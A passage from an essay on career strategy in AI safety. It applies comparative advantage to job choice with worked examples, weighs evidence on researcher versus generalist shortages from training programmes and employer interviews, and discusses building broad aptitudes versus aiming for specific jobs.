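| Outputs multiply | 7 | **8** | 0 |
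| Returns increase (squares) | 50 | 20 | **121** |

80,000 Hours tries most of these models in an appendix and concludes that Dave should still do research when outputs multiply. But it assumes he produces 3 units of outreach instead of 4, so keeping him in research gives 7 × 1 = 7, while swapping jobs gives 2 × 3 = 6. With 4 units, swapping would give 2 × 4 = 8, and Dave should do outreach.

The textbook method gives the same answer as the multiplied version. Carlie gives up 7 ÷ 2 = 3.5 units of outreach for every unit of research she does, while Dave gives up 4. Carlie therefore has the lower opportunity cost for research, so by Ricardo's ratios she has the comparative advantage in it.

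The two answers differ because they come from different tests. With one place in each role, Carlie should do outreach if she would lose more units than Dave by leaving it:

7 − 2 > 4 − 1

That is true, since 5 is more than 3. When outputs multiply, she should do outreach only if she would lose a larger proportion of her output than Dave would:

7 ÷ 2 > 4 ÷ 1

Whether moving Carlie into research and Dave into outreach helps depends on how the two outputs combine. The move doubles the research, from 1 to 2, and cuts the outreach by 43%, from 7 to 4. This lowers the combined output from 8 to 6 if the two add, but raises it from 7 to 8 if they multiply.

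Economists who study how workers are matched to jobs make the same distinction. Acemoglu's *Superstars and Top Inequality* (2015) explains that proportional differences in productivity matter when an employer can hire as many people as it likes, because it can replace one excellent worker with two who are half as productive and cost half as much. If each job has room for only one person, the employer can't do that, and absolute differences matter instead. For trade, Ronald Jones's rule, as given in MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.581 International Trade* (2013), is to choose the assignment that maximises the sum of the logarithms of productivity, which is the same as maximising the product.

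The two tests often agree. Suppose one person is better at both jobs, and both people achieve more in the same job. If the stronger person's percentage lead is at least as large in that job as in the other, both tests assign them to it. Carlie's lead over Dave is 100% in research but 75% in outreach, so the tests can disagree about her.

The test based on proportions is easier to use because the two kinds of work don't need a common unit. Someone could count research in papers and outreach in talks and get the same answer as with a common unit. The test based on differences requires an opinion about how many talks are worth one paper.

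Each model fits only part of AI safety. The outputs of jobs at unrelated organisations are closer to adding, since a policy group in Brussels can do well even if a laboratory in California does badly. Within one team, they are usually closer to multiplying, because a bad manager or unreliable software holds back everyone's work.

Money and labour also complement each other. 80,000 Hours gives an example of sixty people who could either do direct work, which costs $2 per person to fund, or take well-paid jobs and donate. Thirty of them could each do 3 units of direct work or donate $4, and the other thirty could each do 1 unit or donate $2. If the weaker thirty all donate, their $60 funds the stronger thirty, who produce 90 units. If twenty of the stronger people donate instead, their $80 funds the other forty, who produce only 60 units. The weaker thirty should therefore take the well-paid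 jobs, even though they would each donate half as much.

### When do other people's choices matter?

Dave should consider research only because a second person in outreach would add little or because the two roles depend on each other. 80,000 Hours adds that comparative advantage matters only if other people respond to what you choose and the group's skills match its needs poorly.

Suppose Dave already has the only outreach post and won't leave it. Carlie would add nothing there, so she should do research, where she adds 2 units. But if the post is still open, hiring Carlie over Dave would produce 7 units, even if Dave did nothing useful afterwards. That is more than the 6 they would produce together with Carlie in research and Dave in outreach. Dave's insistence on outreach is therefore a reason for Carlie to give it up only if she can't get the job instead of him.

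Dave takes a bigger risk than Carlie by acting on comparative advantage, because his research is worth little unless she fills the outreach post. If the chance is q that Carlie will take whichever job he leaves open, and she will otherwise quit the field, he should expect a total of 1 + 7q units from choosing research and 4 + 2q from choosing outreach. Research is therefore better only if q is above 60%. A newcomer who takes an unglamorous job in the hope that a stranger will fill the other one should ask whether the chance is that high.

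How well people respond to unfilled jobs depends on how news of them spreads, whether people act on it, and whether they agree about what matters. In 2018, 80,000 Hours thought effective altruism was responsive enough for comparative advantage to deserve some weight. AI safety may be less responsive because its researchers disagree sharply about which approaches work. Someone who considers an interpretability project useless won't take a job on it just because you left.

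Suppose a group needs equal numbers of researchers and operations staff. If half its members are best at research and half at operations, everyone can do what they are best at. But if 70% are best at research, some of the extra 20% should do operations. Current shortages in AI safety may be of this kind. The case for switching is strongest for people who are nearly as good at operations as at research, because they give up the least.

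80,000 Hours isn't sure how much comparative advantage matters in large populations, where adding one person to a role hardly changes the value of adding another. A second operations person may have nothing to do in a team of five, but in a field of thousands one more is worth almost as much as the last, so people can usually just choose the job in which they would achieve most.

### Relative fit

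80,000 Hours added relative fit, the comparison with other members of one's community, to its career framework as a way of including comparative advantage:

long-term impact = (career capital + role impact) × (personal fit + relative fit)

Effective altruism attracts many strong philosophers, so a philosopher who seems outstanding to the public might have only ordinary relative fit for a philosophy job there. Todd suggests keeping personal fit in the formula because it leads to achievements and satisfaction, and because the community may not respond to your choices.

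He calls the formula very rough, and it fails in his own example. Dave is 57% as productive as Carlie in outreach and 50% as productive in research, and outreach does more good, so Dave would score higher in outreach on every factor to do with impact. The formula favors research for Dave only if the role impact of outreach is set at what a second person would add, which is nothing. Relative fit is a useful reminder that a skill may be common in the field, but it can't identify people's comparative advantage, because it compares them with others in one job at a time.

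### Should people swap causes?

Besides skill, people who can cooperate differ in working hours, location, pay and tolerance of risk (Melchin, 2018, *Comparative advantage in the talent market*). Someone who can live cheaply and has no dependants may have a comparative advantage in a badly paid job, even if several other people would do it equally well. Someone who can cope with probable failure may have a comparative advantage in starting ambitious projects. If a strong candidate can't afford to accept the salary, Melchin suggests looking for a donor to top it up, and knows of cases where this has happened.

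Melchin also argues that people should sometimes work on a cause they don't think is the most important. Allison cares most about animals but has a doctorate in machine learning. Bettina thinks AI matters more but is an economist who has campaigned against factory farming. Suppose Allison would do 10 units of work on AI or 4 on factory farming, and Bettina would do 3 on AI or 9 on factory farming. If each follows her own priorities, AI gets 3 units and factory farming gets 4. If they swap, AI gets 10 and factory farming gets 9. Both causes gain, so the two women don't have to agree about which matters more.

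Motivation matters, and critics told Melchin that people wouldn't have enough of it, but in this example the swap helps both causes as long as each woman works at more than 44% of her normal productivity (4 ÷ 9). The objection that people don't make such swaps is harder to answer. If Allison moves to AI and Bettina then changes her mind, farming loses Allison's 4 units and gets nothing in return. Melchin thinks nobody may be moving because nobody expects anyone else to, and proposes arranging explicit trades or asking a donor to compensate the cause that someone leaves.

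A swap between friends who trust each other seems realistic, though probably rare. It might be easier within AI safety, where someone who favours policy but programs well could swap with someone who favours technical research but knows how a legislature works. Both would still be working to prevent the same disaster, which should help them stay motivated.

### Why it is hard to know your own

Some people use comparative advantage as a reason not to apply for jobs. In *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, West (2022) describes applicants to the Centre for Effective Altruism who say they are the best in the world at running their employer's obscure database and conclude that they should stay there. West replies that they have considered only what they can supply, not what anyone needs. A middling graphic designer at a useful organisation may do more good than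 the world's best expert on a database that hardly matters.

A commenter on the post makes the same point with a textbook example. The basketball player LeBron James could spend two hours mowing his lawn or filming an advertisement for $30,000. Even if he could mow lawns faster than anyone else in the world and were only an ordinary celebrity, he should film the advertisement.

West has found that comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps them. Applicants can't see who else has applied but the hiring manager can, so West wants people to apply even if they suspect they should stay where they are, and to let the employer compare them with the other applicants. The exception is when two friends are the only candidates for the same two jobs.

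Heckman (2023), in *Notes on “Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities”*, describes the general problem of matching workers to jobs so that their total output is as high as possible, given what each worker would produce in each job. With two people and two jobs there are only two possible arrangements, but with ten of each there are more than 3.6 million, too many to compare by hand even with full information. A computer could easily find the best one, but nobody has a table of what each person in AI safety would achieve in each job.

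Salaries are a less reliable guide to comparative advantage in AI safety than in an ordinary market. If every job paid what it was worth to society, people could find their comparative advantage by taking the best-paid offer, but salaries in AI safety also depend on how much money the employer has. An AI company can pay more than a charity for the same engineer, partly because it can sell products that the engineer improves.

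Many people compare themselves with their friends instead. Melchin and 80,000 Hours warn that this is misleading, because people tend to befriend others like themselves. If all your friends are excellent at starting organisations, you may decide that your comparative advantage lies elsewhere, even though hardly anyone in the wider field can start one. Comparing yourself with the general public causes the opposite mistake, because you may be more analytical than most people and still be unremarkable among applicants for research jobs.

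Comparative advantage also changes as people join the field. A commenter on Melchin's post imagined someone who is better than a colleague at both operations and research but takes an operations job because the need is greater there. A few years later, someone better at operations joins, and by then the first person would find it hard to return to research. 80,000 Hours expects a growing community to become more like the general population, so a skill that is scarce in AI safety but common elsewhere, such as accounting, may not stay scarce. This is a reason to be careful about retraining for it.

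In *Some stories about comparative advantage*, Kuhn says he is glad he ignored his comparative advantage and helped run a student effective altruism group, although he wasn't the best person for it. This common use of the term confuses comparative advantage with fit. If nobody better was willing to run the group at the time, running it may well have been his comparative advantage.

### How to get some evidence

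80,000 Hours recommends first ranking jobs by how much you would achieve in each if nobody else's choice mattered, then changing that ranking only as far as the evidence about other people justifies. The best evidence comes from comparing two people who know each other and are considering the same two jobs.

Todd did this in the early days of 80,000 Hours. He and a colleague, Matt, could each run the organisation or earn money to fund it. They judged that Todd would be better at running it and Matt could earn more. Todd became chief executive, even though he might have achieved more by earning if he hadn't had Matt to consider.

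Someone without an obvious partner can look for a useful skill that few others in the field have. Greg Lewis trained as a doctor, then concluded that he could do more good outside medicine. Few researchers in effective altruism were doctors, and links with public health mattered for problems such as pandemics, so he thought his comparative advantage was probably in researching biological risks. A former civil servant or an experienced recruiter might be in a similar position in AI safety.

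Applications provide evidence too. A software engineer who commented on West's post had little luck with engineering jobs in effective altruism but kept winning small prizes in its writing contests. The engineer wondered whether to combine engineering and writing by explaining technical research. A few small prizes are weak evidence, but the judges saw the other entries, so the prizes are more informative about comparative advantage than the engineer's own opinion of the writing.

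### A researcher and a research manager

Suppose an AI safety team has six researchers who each produce one unit of useful research a year. It can afford to hire two more people. Elise and Karim both want to do research, but the team has no manager.

| Person | Output as a researcher | Effect as a manager |
|---|---|---|
| Elise | 1.5 units | Raises the output of all the researchers by 25% |
| Karim | 1.3 units | Raises the output of all the researchers by 5% |

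If a typical manager would raise output by 20%, Elise's fit is 1.25 for management and 1.5 for research, so research suits her better. She is also a better researcher than Karim. But if she manages and he does research, the team produces (6 + 1.3) × 1.25, or about 9.1 units. It produces 8.8 if they both do research, and 7.9 if Karim manages and Elise does research. So Elise should manage, and the team would be better off with no manager than with Karim as manager.

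Whether Elise should manage depends on the size of the team. With three other researchers instead of six, the team would produce about 5.4 units if she managed it and 5.8 if she and Karim both did research. With these figures, she should manage only if there are at least five other researchers. Her enjoyment also matters, so if she would quit management after a year but do research for ten, a gain of 0.3 units a year isn't enough reason to manage.

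Most real choices involve a third person. Suppose an experienced manager called Dora also applies, and would raise the team's output by 20%. If Elise does research and Dora manages, the team produces (6 + 1.5) × 1.2 = 9 units, almost the same as with Elise managing and Karim doing research. The choice now depends more on what Karim and Dora would do if the team rejected them than on the difference in output. If Karim would take a research job that another safety team couldn't otherwise fill, and Dora would go back to a bank, the team should hire Dora and let Elise do research. If Dora would manage another safety team and Karim would leave the field, the team should hire Karim and have Elise manage.

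### What to ask a hiring manager

Elise can't work this out alone, but the person hiring for the team may know most of it. An applicant who has reached the final stage, or has an offer, could ask:

- How much would the team achieve with you in the post, and how much with the next-best candidate?
- How large a yearly donation would the organisation accept in place of you, and in place of that candidate?
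- What would the other finalists probably do if they didn't get the job?
- Would the post stay empty if you declined, and for how long?
- Which other post is the organisation struggling to fill, and would it rather have you there?
- If it hired two people for this role, how much would the second add?

The other finalists' alternatives are the easiest factor to neglect. The better those alternatives are, the stronger the case for taking the job yourself, because the field would lose less if the other finalists were rejected. A hiring manager shouldn't name the other candidates but can often say whether they have offers from similar organisations. Some hiring managers already avoid hiring people who would do far more good elsewhere.

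Employers' estimates of what a hire is worth in donations need careful interpretation. In surveys from 2017 and 2018, the typical leader of an effective altruism organisation said their organisation would give up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior employee, and millions to keep a senior one. 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value…* (2018) acknowledged that critics found this hard to reconcile with how slowly the same organisations were hiring. The sums may mean little in themselves, but comparing one manager's figures for two candidates can still show whether the gap between the candidates is large or small.

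A hiring manager also wants to fill the post, so they may exaggerate how badly the team needs you. Elise could ask a manager at an organisation that wants her as a researcher the same questions, and then ask both managers what would change their minds. If both say their second choice is nearly as good, she loses little by choosing the job she does best.

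## Why do so many newcomers aim for research, and is that a mistake?

Like Elise, many newcomers would rather do research than manage it. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* gives this as one reason research managers are hard to find. Most organisers of university AI safety groups also want to become researchers, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, although running a group is close to a field-builder's job. Some people who run training programmes now think the field attracts too many would-be researchers and too few people who can run things.

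### How lopsided is the training?

Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that runs several of these programmes, argued in April that AI safety's biggest shortage had shifted from researchers to generalists. It relied on an estimate that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while about seven programmes for other kinds of work would train around 300.

Both totals are rough. The research figure is partly projected from data that end in late 2024. It includes policy research and double-counts anyone who does two fellowships in a year. Much of it comes from SPAR, a programme run by Kairos in which newcomers do a first project with a mentor. SPAR expected to take more than 500 people in a single round. The 300 include journalists, founders and people going into government. Field-building organisations probably hire only five to ten generalists a year from all these programmes.

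The same field-builders think that a few thousand people work as researchers in AI safety and a few hundred do everything else. The training, at seven or eight to one, is therefore about as lopsided as the jobs. It is too lopsided only if the field needs a different mix of people from the one it has.

Job adverts for research roles tend to attract dozens of qualified applicants. Adverts for other roles often attract hundreds of applicants, of whom no more than five meet the core requirements of commitment to the mission, knowledge of AI safety and general competence. These figures come from the field-builders' own hiring and from anecdotes from organisations the field-builders don't name.

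But many newcomers want other work. About 1,500 people applied to the first Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists that Kairos runs with Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the projects of those who got in. For comparison, MATS (2026) had about 2,200 applicants for its summer cohort, and MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* puts a typical cohort at about 120 fellows.

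| Programme in 2026 | Main type of work | Applicants | Places | Applicants per place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator Residency | Generalist | 1,500 | 27 | 56 |
| MATS, summer | Research | 2,200 | About 120 | 18 |
| SPAR, latest round | Research | 6,000 | More than 500 | Under 12 |

Some people probably applied to all three, and the numbers don't measure how good the applicants were. Pivotal, a smaller research fellowship, typically accepts about 3% of applicants, so some research programmes have more applicants per place than MATS. But the Generator Residency was harder to get into than these programmes, and it should have been easier if newcomers were avoiding generalist work.

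Research has also become much more crowded. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to its co-director, Ryan Kidd, in a discussion of his article *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025).

### What employers say they lack

The most detailed evidence on what employers want comes from 23 interviews that John Teichman conducted for MATS in late 2025. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and they included funders, think tanks, AI companies, nonprofits and government bodies. MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study.

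The technical organisations complained most about a lack of senior researchers to supervise junior ones. A team might have the money for five more junior researchers but only one person able to supervise them, and that person can't take on all five without supervising them less well. The team therefore hires only people who need very little help, and turns away beginners who would have become good researchers. A few large organisations had enough supervisors but were limited in how many people they could hire.

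The interviewees also expected more demand for Amplifiers, MATS's term for people who are best at managing and communicating. Such forecasts may not be reliable, and MATS hasn't formally checked how accurate those in its 2024 report were.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* covers more kinds of work but relies on weaker evidence. Its author had been in the field for four months when the review came out. She used published posts and documents, along with five interviews she held with senior operations staff. She agrees that senior researchers are scarce, and thinks operations jobs, especially senior ones, are among the hardest to fill. Employers want people who are both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find committed juniors and experienced people who lack that commitment.

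The review found no solid data on whether the field has enough leaders or founders. A shortage of leaders would be hard to see from outside, because a researcher may fill a leadership vacancy out of duty when nobody else will.

These three sources are less independent than they look, so any agreement among them partly reflects a shared opinion. The review relies heavily on MATS, and on Kidd in particular, for most of its sections. Kidd also guided and edited the report on the MATS interviews. 80,000 Hours drew up its list of overlooked roles after talking to him, although it adds that other leaders say similar things.

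### How a newcomer ends up in research

Suppose Jonas has just finished a computer science degree, wants to work on AI safety, and doesn't know which job would suit him. Several things push him towards research, even if he has no special talent for it.

He can easily find out what to do next if he chooses research. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) arranges the field's programmes in a grid by type of work and by how much preparation they require. On the technical side, Jonas could take an introductory course from BlueDot, move on to ARENA or SPAR, and then apply to MATS or to a fellowship at Anthropic or OpenAI. At the middle level, the grid lists nine technical programmes and five for generalists, two of which train journalists and communicators. At the top level, the generalist column consists of incubators for founders and "real jobs". If Jonas wanted to run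 operations for somebody else's organisation, he would have to go straight from a first project to employment. (The grid's author filled it in with help from an AI model and admits that the placements are partly guesswork.)

A research fellowship would also give Jonas a credential that employers recognise. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that fellowships let people prove their commitment and learn about the field, but mostly select for research skills. People without those skills usually need personal contacts to get a first job. Even would-be founders often need a research record before an incubator or funder will take them seriously. Some fellows may therefore be doing research mainly to get into the field, and counting all fellows as aspiring researchers exaggerates how many people have settled on research. Those fellows may still become researchers, since field-builders report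 that few fellows move into other work.

If a fellowship rejects Jonas, its letter will probably encourage him to reapply. The grid's creator collected rejection letters from more than 20 programmes, and almost all of them invited people to reapply. That is good advice for someone who narrowly missed a place, but not for someone who would be better at another kind of work. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, is one exception. It has seven versions of its letter, including one for people who applied to the wrong track.

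Pay also pushes newcomers towards research, because technical jobs usually pay better, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Some generalist jobs do pay well. In 2026, Kairos offered generalists $105,000 to $145,000, or up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area, and heads of programmes there up to $270,000. But Kairos had just raised $50 million, and many small nonprofits probably couldn't match those salaries.

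Research may also bring more status. In most companies and political parties, people compete to become the leader, who gets more money and attention than the specialists. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that leading an AI safety organisation involves more risk and responsibility than research, often for no extra reward. Kidd attributes this to the field's early figures, many of whom were academics or technical staff. He thinks their successors still admire original ideas more than the ability to raise money and organise people. He also complains that the founders interviewed on the 80,000 Hours podcast nearly always have research-heavy roles.

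Kidd calls his article "a lot of hot takes" and acknowledges that, as a founder, he has a vested interest in the subject. Two of his examples, Buck Shlegeris and Beth Barnes, are also hard to interpret. Both lead organisations and do research, so their high standing doesn't show whether people admire them for their leadership or their research.

Advisers may also steer newcomers toward research by recommending the career they know best. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that many leaders of AI safety nonprofits are or were researchers, but it gives no statistics, and there is no direct evidence that their backgrounds influence their advice. 80,000 Hours, at least, now publicly encourages people to consider management, operations and founding organisations.

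### When copying makes sense for each person

Jonas may also choose research because other sensible people have chosen it. This can be reasonable for him, but when many people do the same, the whole group can end up making the wrong choice. Economists call this an information cascade.

Suppose the field needs either researchers or managers more, and each newcomer has private evidence that points to the right answer two-thirds of the time. They choose one after another, and can see what earlier people chose but not why. If the first two choose research, the third should do the same even if her own evidence favours management, because their two pieces of evidence outweigh her one. The fourth person learns nothing from the third's choice, so she and everyone after her are in the same position.

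The first two people are both right with a probability of 4/9 and both wrong with a probability of 1/9. If they choose differently, their choices cancel out and the next two start afresh. (This assumes that people follow their own evidence when everything else is balanced.) The chance that everyone eventually settles on the wrong job is therefore:

(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

If 100 people each voted using only their own evidence, the majority would almost never be wrong. When people copy each other instead, nearly all of that evidence is wasted. Jonas can recover some of it by asking people why they chose research. If 40 of his friends all copied the same two people, he would learn no more from the 40 than from those two.

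Copying other people's career choices is riskier when the field's needs change. If Jonas follows friends who chose research in 2023, he is responding to the shortages of 2023. But people who rush into management after reading about a shortage could make the same mistake. Kairos reports that many people have started moving from research to generalist work since April 2026, and MATS has added a track for founders and field-builders. Anyone who retrains now will compete with them.

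It is unknown how much newcomers to AI safety copy each other. Many have degrees in computer science or mathematics and might choose research even if they had never met another applicant.

### Are too many people choosing research?

The organisations that warn most loudly about a shortage of generalists have something to gain from doing so. Kairos runs a programme for generalists, and MATS says on the page for its new *Founding and Field-Building* track that important organisations are increasingly "bottlenecked by management and scaling". But both also train many researchers and could have kept doing so without mentioning the imbalance, so their warnings deserve more weight, although neither has published hiring data that an outsider could check.

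Kidd wants more founders partly so that the field can train and employ more researchers, not because he thinks too many people want to be researchers. By his figures, the number of researchers working in the field grows by about 25% a year, while applications from people who want to mentor at MATS grow by 50%. If he is right, Jonas hasn't necessarily chosen the wrong career, but the job he is training for may not exist yet.

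The shortage of senior researchers makes it harder to judge whether newcomers are wrong to aim for research. If the field stopped training junior researchers, its shortage of supervisors would be even worse in five years. But training more juniors than anyone can supervise doesn't produce many senior researchers either. The newcomers most likely to relieve the shortage are those who already have research experience from another field, or who can learn with little supervision.

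Some critics also doubt that people without research experience should lead AI safety organisations. One argues, in a reply to Kidd, that the best organisations came from founders who wrote a great deal and worked out their own view of the problem. A nonprofit that makes something useless can waste money for years unless its leader notices, whereas a company would eventually run out of customers. Another critic thinks that people overestimate how much good they do by recruiting and training others, because the recruits often drift towards easier problems that don't matter.

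If these critics are right, a few years of research could be good preparation for running something. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that an excellent researcher is unlikely to also be an excellent leader. Both can be true if leaders need to understand research well enough to judge it but don't need to be outstanding at it. In that case, Jonas could start in research, but staying there only for the prestige could still be a mistake.

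### Do employers overlook good applicants?

Many experienced people who want generalist jobs say that the hard part is getting into the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) is based on interviews with 18 professionals who had seriously tried to enter the field and seven people who lead organisations or recruit for them. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. A hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no more than five meet the core requirements.

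The two figures may describe different stages of hiring. One organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. An organisation could easily receive twenty good CVs and find only three or four good candidates after work trials.

But the employers may also be testing people badly. One applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months. Another had to take a test of different skills from those the job description emphasised. A third, with ten years' experience in product management, was told to build something to show initiative, but nobody could tell her what sort of project would count. Three organisations admitted that they had trouble judging experience from outside the field. In the discussion below the article, a public health worker describes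 hearing several times that people from government are too rigid for AI safety.

Most of the interviewees came forward after reading an earlier article on the same problem, so the sample probably contains too many people who had struggled. The interviews also can't show whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well.

Much of the disagreement is about how long it takes to learn enough about AI safety. A generalist at a think tank covering dozens of subjects argued that a good manager can learn a new one in two or three weeks. A field-builder who hires generalists replied that AI safety can take months to learn, and that some people never manage it. In a small organisation, a programme manager makes strategic decisions every week, and newcomers often get the field's priorities wrong. If the think-tank worker is right, employers are rejecting capable people for lacking knowledge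 they could gain in their first month. An organisation could test this for a particular job by hiring two experienced managers from outside the field on three-month contracts and recording which of their decisions somebody else had to correct.

### Too few applicants, or too few acceptable ones?

People use the word "shortage" for three different situations, and a newcomer should respond differently to each.

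| Situation | What happens when a job is advertised | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Few people apply | The employer gets a handful of applications | Applying |
| Many apply but few are acceptable | The employer gets hundreds and rejects nearly all of them for good reasons | Gaining whatever the rejected applicants lack |
| Employers overlook acceptable people | The employer gets hundreds and misses some who could do the job | Getting someone to see your work, or better hiring |

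Hardly any evidence supports the first explanation. A commenter on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* argues that people wouldn't have to work unpaid for months to get a job if demand for generalists were so high, and suggests saying that the field lacks "highly skilled generalists" instead. Ben West, who hires for such jobs, replies that this is hard to put in an advert. If he asks for somebody "senior", talented young people don't apply. If he asks for somebody "highly skilled", he mostly learns who is confident. If he relies on recommendations, he never meets anyone outside his own circle.

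The difference matters because one more acceptable applicant helps much more when there are few others. Suppose three acceptable people apply for an operations job and 40 for a research job, and each employer can identify the best. If ability follows a bell curve, adding a fourth acceptable applicant for the operations job raises the expected ability of the person hired by about 0.18 standard deviations. Adding a 41st for the research job raises it by about 0.01. If the two jobs are equally important and ability matters equally in both, Jonas would do about 18 times as much good by being an acceptable applicant for operations as by being one for research.

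Jonas first has to be acceptable. If he has a 50% chance of being acceptable for the research job, operations is the better choice as long as his chance of being acceptable for that job is above about 3%. But if 300 people apply for the operations job and only three are acceptable, the average applicant's chance is 1%. At those odds, Jonas would do more good by applying for research, despite the competition. If the operations employer would overlook half of the acceptable outsiders, he would need about a 6% chance of being acceptable for operations to be the better choice.

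So generalist work isn't an easy alternative for people who were turned down for research fellowships. In the MATS track for founders and field-builders, one mentor asks for experience such as helping a start-up grow as an early employee, rising quickly for five years at a top consultancy, or leading a fellowship. Jonas has done none of these, but he could start by running a university group or a conference, or by working for a few years in a well-managed organisation outside AI safety. Someone who has already managed 30 people is in a much better position, since 80,000 Hours thinks they could make a big difference even with little direct AI experience.

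People who already have the skills should find out whether employers have seen them. Someone who has applied for ten jobs and never reached a work test has learned little about their ability to do the work, and might do better to offer to do a short paid project for one organisation than to apply for another job. West advises applicants to show that they have succeeded at the kind of work they want to be hired for, which usually doesn't mean writing articles about AI. If someone reaches several work tests and fails them all, the problem is more likely to be a lack of skill, or of practice at that kind of test.

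Setting a limit on the search is also sensible. Seven of the 18 professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had come to feel they couldn't keep going, and some had families to support. Kairos is piloting a shared database of applicants and people who have been through training programmes, which may eventually help employers find people like them.

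## Should you build broad skills or aim for one job?

Jonas might work for a few years outside AI safety before applying for jobs in the field. That plan works only if his skills are still useful when he applies, and he can't know which jobs will exist by then. In 2021 Karnofsky addressed this uncertainty by advising people early in their careers to choose an aptitude first and the exact job later. An aptitude is a cluster of skills that people can build in many jobs and use in many others. His nine examples include running organisations, researching difficult questions, communicating ideas, working in government and software engineering.

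### Why start with an aptitude?

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that most people are wrong about where they will be working in ten years. He imagined two project managers. One hopes to manage projects for an effective altruist organisation, while the other only wants to find out whether she is good at managing projects and get better at it. Twenty years later, the effective altruist organisations don't need project managers, but an AI company has an unusual job for a good manager that nobody could have foreseen. Karnofsky thinks the second manager was right to ask whether she was good at the work.

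But the first manager may be just as skilled by then. Her plan does harm only if it keeps her in project management after she has good reason to think she should do something else.

Progress in an aptitude is also easier to judge than progress towards a job. Suppose Petra wants to work at a particular think tank, which hires one person every two years. If she hasn't got in after four years, she can't tell whether she was unsuitable or two people were slightly better. If she instead aims to get good at explaining technical subjects to politicians, colleagues in any job that involves this can tell her how she is doing, even if they have no interest in AI.

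Karnofsky also thinks that how good someone is at an aptitude usually matters more than which aptitude they choose. His rule of thumb is to pick the aptitude where the fewest people are more in demand than you. But people can't predict much about this early in their careers, so his argument is a better reason to find out quickly what you are good at than to trust your first guess.

Some people will become excellent at something AI safety turns out not to need. Karnofsky thinks they can still do a lot of good by donating, by getting successful colleagues interested in the problem, and by staying ready to switch if a use for their skills appears. Staying ready takes savings, contacts in the field and a willingness to accept less pay and status, and he considers it hard. He still expects such a person to do more good than someone barely holding on to a prized job. He offers no data for that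 comparison, which assumes the person would switch when asked.

### How can you tell whether you are on track?

For people who run or support organisations, Karnofsky looks at ordinary signs of good performance, such as promotions, pay rises and reviews. The best sign is that your closest colleagues would recommend you enthusiastically, if they and the organisation are impressive. He especially likes small, growing organisations, where a newcomer can try several kinds of work. He thinks beginners should care more about performing well than about the organisation's mission, and give the mission more weight once they stop improving quickly.

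These signs can also depend on which jobs happen to be vacant. A company that doubles in size may promote mediocre people because it needs managers, while a shrinking one can't promote anybody. An enthusiastic reference from a good manager is probably better evidence than a job title.

Karnofsky gives four milestones for independent research:

- You keep setting time aside for it and producing written work. He expects many people to find this the hardest.
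- You have made several points that you judge to be new, correct and reasonably important.
- Several people whose judgement you respect, and who have thought seriously about the subject, agree with you.
- You have met people who could lead you to funding or a job.

He guesses that someone extremely well suited to the work would reach most of these within a year of full-time effort, or within two to three years at one day a week. The part-time schedule totals only about half a year of work, but he thinks ideas also develop between working days. He counts from when a person first sets time aside, including any months they then spend procrastinating.

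Karnofsky calls this a very rough guess. He had in mind questions that one person can study with a laptop, such as how likely a global catastrophe is. An experimenter who needs collaborators and computing power might take longer. The second milestone relies on self-assessment, so the third deserves more weight. Someone who hasn't reached the milestones after a year is less likely to be outstanding, but could still be better than most of the others likely to take a research job.

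A would-be communicator should first choose an audience they understand better than most people in the field, such as trade unionists or army officers. Any job that involves addressing that audience and getting regular feedback will build the aptitude, even if AI never comes up. Signs of being on track include succeeding by the normal standards of that career or gaining followers for a blog or podcast. Karnofsky thinks two to three years is enough to get a pretty good idea of whether someone is on track. But a large following doesn't show that the audience has understood anything correctly, so someone who wants to explain AI risk should also ask a few listeners what they learned and check their answers with an expert.

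The appeal of ordinary success can also lead people to collect credentials they don't need. One reader who shared Karnofsky's concern for the long-term future estimated that over 60% of their like-minded acquaintances with doctorates from leading universities regretted finishing them. Karnofsky replied that he is sceptical of advanced degrees unless someone is confident they want a career that requires one.

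### When is it better to aim for a particular job?

Karnofsky accepts that some careers have a set path that people have to start early. Academia is the clearest example, since a future professor usually has to pick a field early, earn a doctorate, and then hold a series of academic posts while publishing well. A general talent for research won't make up for skipping these steps.

Some AI safety jobs also require specific experience. MATS reports that people who build safety measures into AI companies' products need senior engineering skills, which usually take years in industry to develop, and that nobody can study this work outside those companies. Governance jobs call for time in government, because much of what officials know, such as when to raise an issue and how to build relationships across party lines, is hard to learn from reading.

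Having a job in mind can also help people decide which skills to build. One reader thought Karnofsky's advice had probably made their plans worse, because it let them carry on much as before with a slight emphasis on general skills. The reader now prefers to ask what has to happen for AI to go well, then learn whatever that requires.

In a new field, people may not need long preparation. Another reader pointed to amateurs who predicted the course of the Covid-19 pandemic better than many experts, and thought that fairly junior people had done much of the most important work in AI safety. Karnofsky agreed that people can rise quickly in neglected areas, but he expects many opportunities in a crisis to go to people who already hold senior posts in AI companies or governments, know how to run large projects, or have spent years working with large AI models.

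The choice also depends on how many employers would want each set of skills. Suppose Petra has a 20% chance of getting into her think tank if she prepares specifically for it. If she instead builds skills that five organisations want, and has a 10% chance at each, her chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Broad preparation gives her a better chance of a job as long as her chance at each organisation is above about 4.4%. But if specific preparation gave her an 80% chance, as it might on a well-defined career path, she would need a chance of about 28% at each of the five for broad preparation to match it.

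These figures are valid only if the five decisions are independent. Many AI safety organisations depend on the same few funders, so several vacancies could close at once if one funder changed its plans. Broad skills would then protect Petra less, unless some of the five organisations had different funders.

### Are there enough useful years left?

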